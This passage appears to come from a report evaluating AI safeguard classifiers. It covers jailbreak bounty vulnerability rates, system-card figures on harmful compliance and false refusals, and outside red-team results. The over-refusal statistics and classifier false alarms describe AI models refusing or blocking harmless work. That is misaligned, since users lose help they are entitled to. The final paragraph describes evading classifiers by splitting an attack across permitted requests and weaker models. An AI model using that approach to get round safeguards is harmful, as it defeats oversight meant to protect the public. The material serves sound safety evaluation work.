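$$P(k)=\frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

Finding 13 vulnerabilities is consistent with an expected number between about 6.9 and 22.2, and finding 2 is consistent with one between 0.24 and 7.2. The table shows ranges like these as rates, using the counts from Cunningham and colleagues.

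| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but its interval contains all of theirs. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is more informative. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the two systems' combined queries. If the systems were equally vulnerable, it would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The counts alone therefore don't show which system is better.

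Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the newer approach made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time, which is better evidence that the approach helps. But the systems guarded different models, and for the last two the researchers raised the maximum reward and replaced four of the eight questions. One person may also find several related attacks, which would make the counts less certain than these calculations suggest.

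The time spent finding attacks provides further evidence. Four attacks on the separate classifiers worked on all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. If both kinds of attack took equally long to find on average, and the times followed an exponential distribution, a single time would be at least 3.7 times the average of four others about 7% of the time.

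That favours the exchange classifier, but the times are self-reported and very few. The final system's only vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest time to a first discovery for any of the four systems, so the other attack on the exchange classifier must have taken less than 30. The average for the cascade of two classifiers was 33 hours.

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade or for the final system, which people attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Later automated attacks have also evaded deployed classifiers. A bounty program can show that a system withstands a certain amount of effort, but more skilled attackers may still succeed.

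### Jailbreaks and false refusals in late 2026

Anthropic now uses similar safeguards on several models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the first Sonnet model to launch with cyber safeguards like those on the company's most capable models (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026).

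Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes cyber safeguards that also use a probe followed by a classifier. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused.

The card also reports how the models, without these extra safeguards, respond to plainly worded requests. The table gives percentages for direct access through the programming interface (API) and for the claude.ai website, where the model also receives standing instructions about safety.

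| Model | Harmless response to harmful request, API | Same, claude.ai | Refusal of harmless request, API | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 99.53 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94 | 99.54 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |

Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on harmful requests sent through the API, mostly on questions about illegal substances. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, framed as harm reduction. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.

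The standing instructions made every model safer, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth used $d'$ to measure how well models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If harmless responses count as refusals, Opus 5's $d'$ was about 4.9 without the instructions and 4.8 with them, so the instructions seem mainly to have made it more cautious.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, shows why the outer safeguards matter for agents. Without them, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. According to the card, the model's cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1.

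False alarms have been a problem for these classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable.

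False alarms also complicate independent testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged API request returned only a refusal. Evaluators could either count this as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8, in which case the score no longer measured Fable 5 alone.

Both September system cards report no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, a category limited to methods that are easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, effective on many tasks and very helpful to an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges in its proposal for rating jailbreaks that there is no agreed scale of severity.

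Anthropic defines a jailbreak more narrowly than most research does. According to SecurityWeek, when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, the company replied that the method only got the model past its conversational refusals. It said a true jailbreak would bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in over 99% of cases, a new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls. That result covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would handle an unfamiliar one.

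Outside testers looked for new attacks on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that got useful information for 2 of 100 queries with both legitimate and harmful uses, and for none of 100 harmful ones. With a sample of that size, the true success rate on harmful queries could still be as high as about 3%. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be used as a weapon.

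A third company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on the task and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, its testers obtained a working exploit by splitting the work into requests that Anthropic's policy permits and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, so Fable 5.1 may have added little. But an exchange classifier can't easily detect this approach, because the harmful purpose may not be visible in any one exchange when the work is spread over separate conversations and different models.
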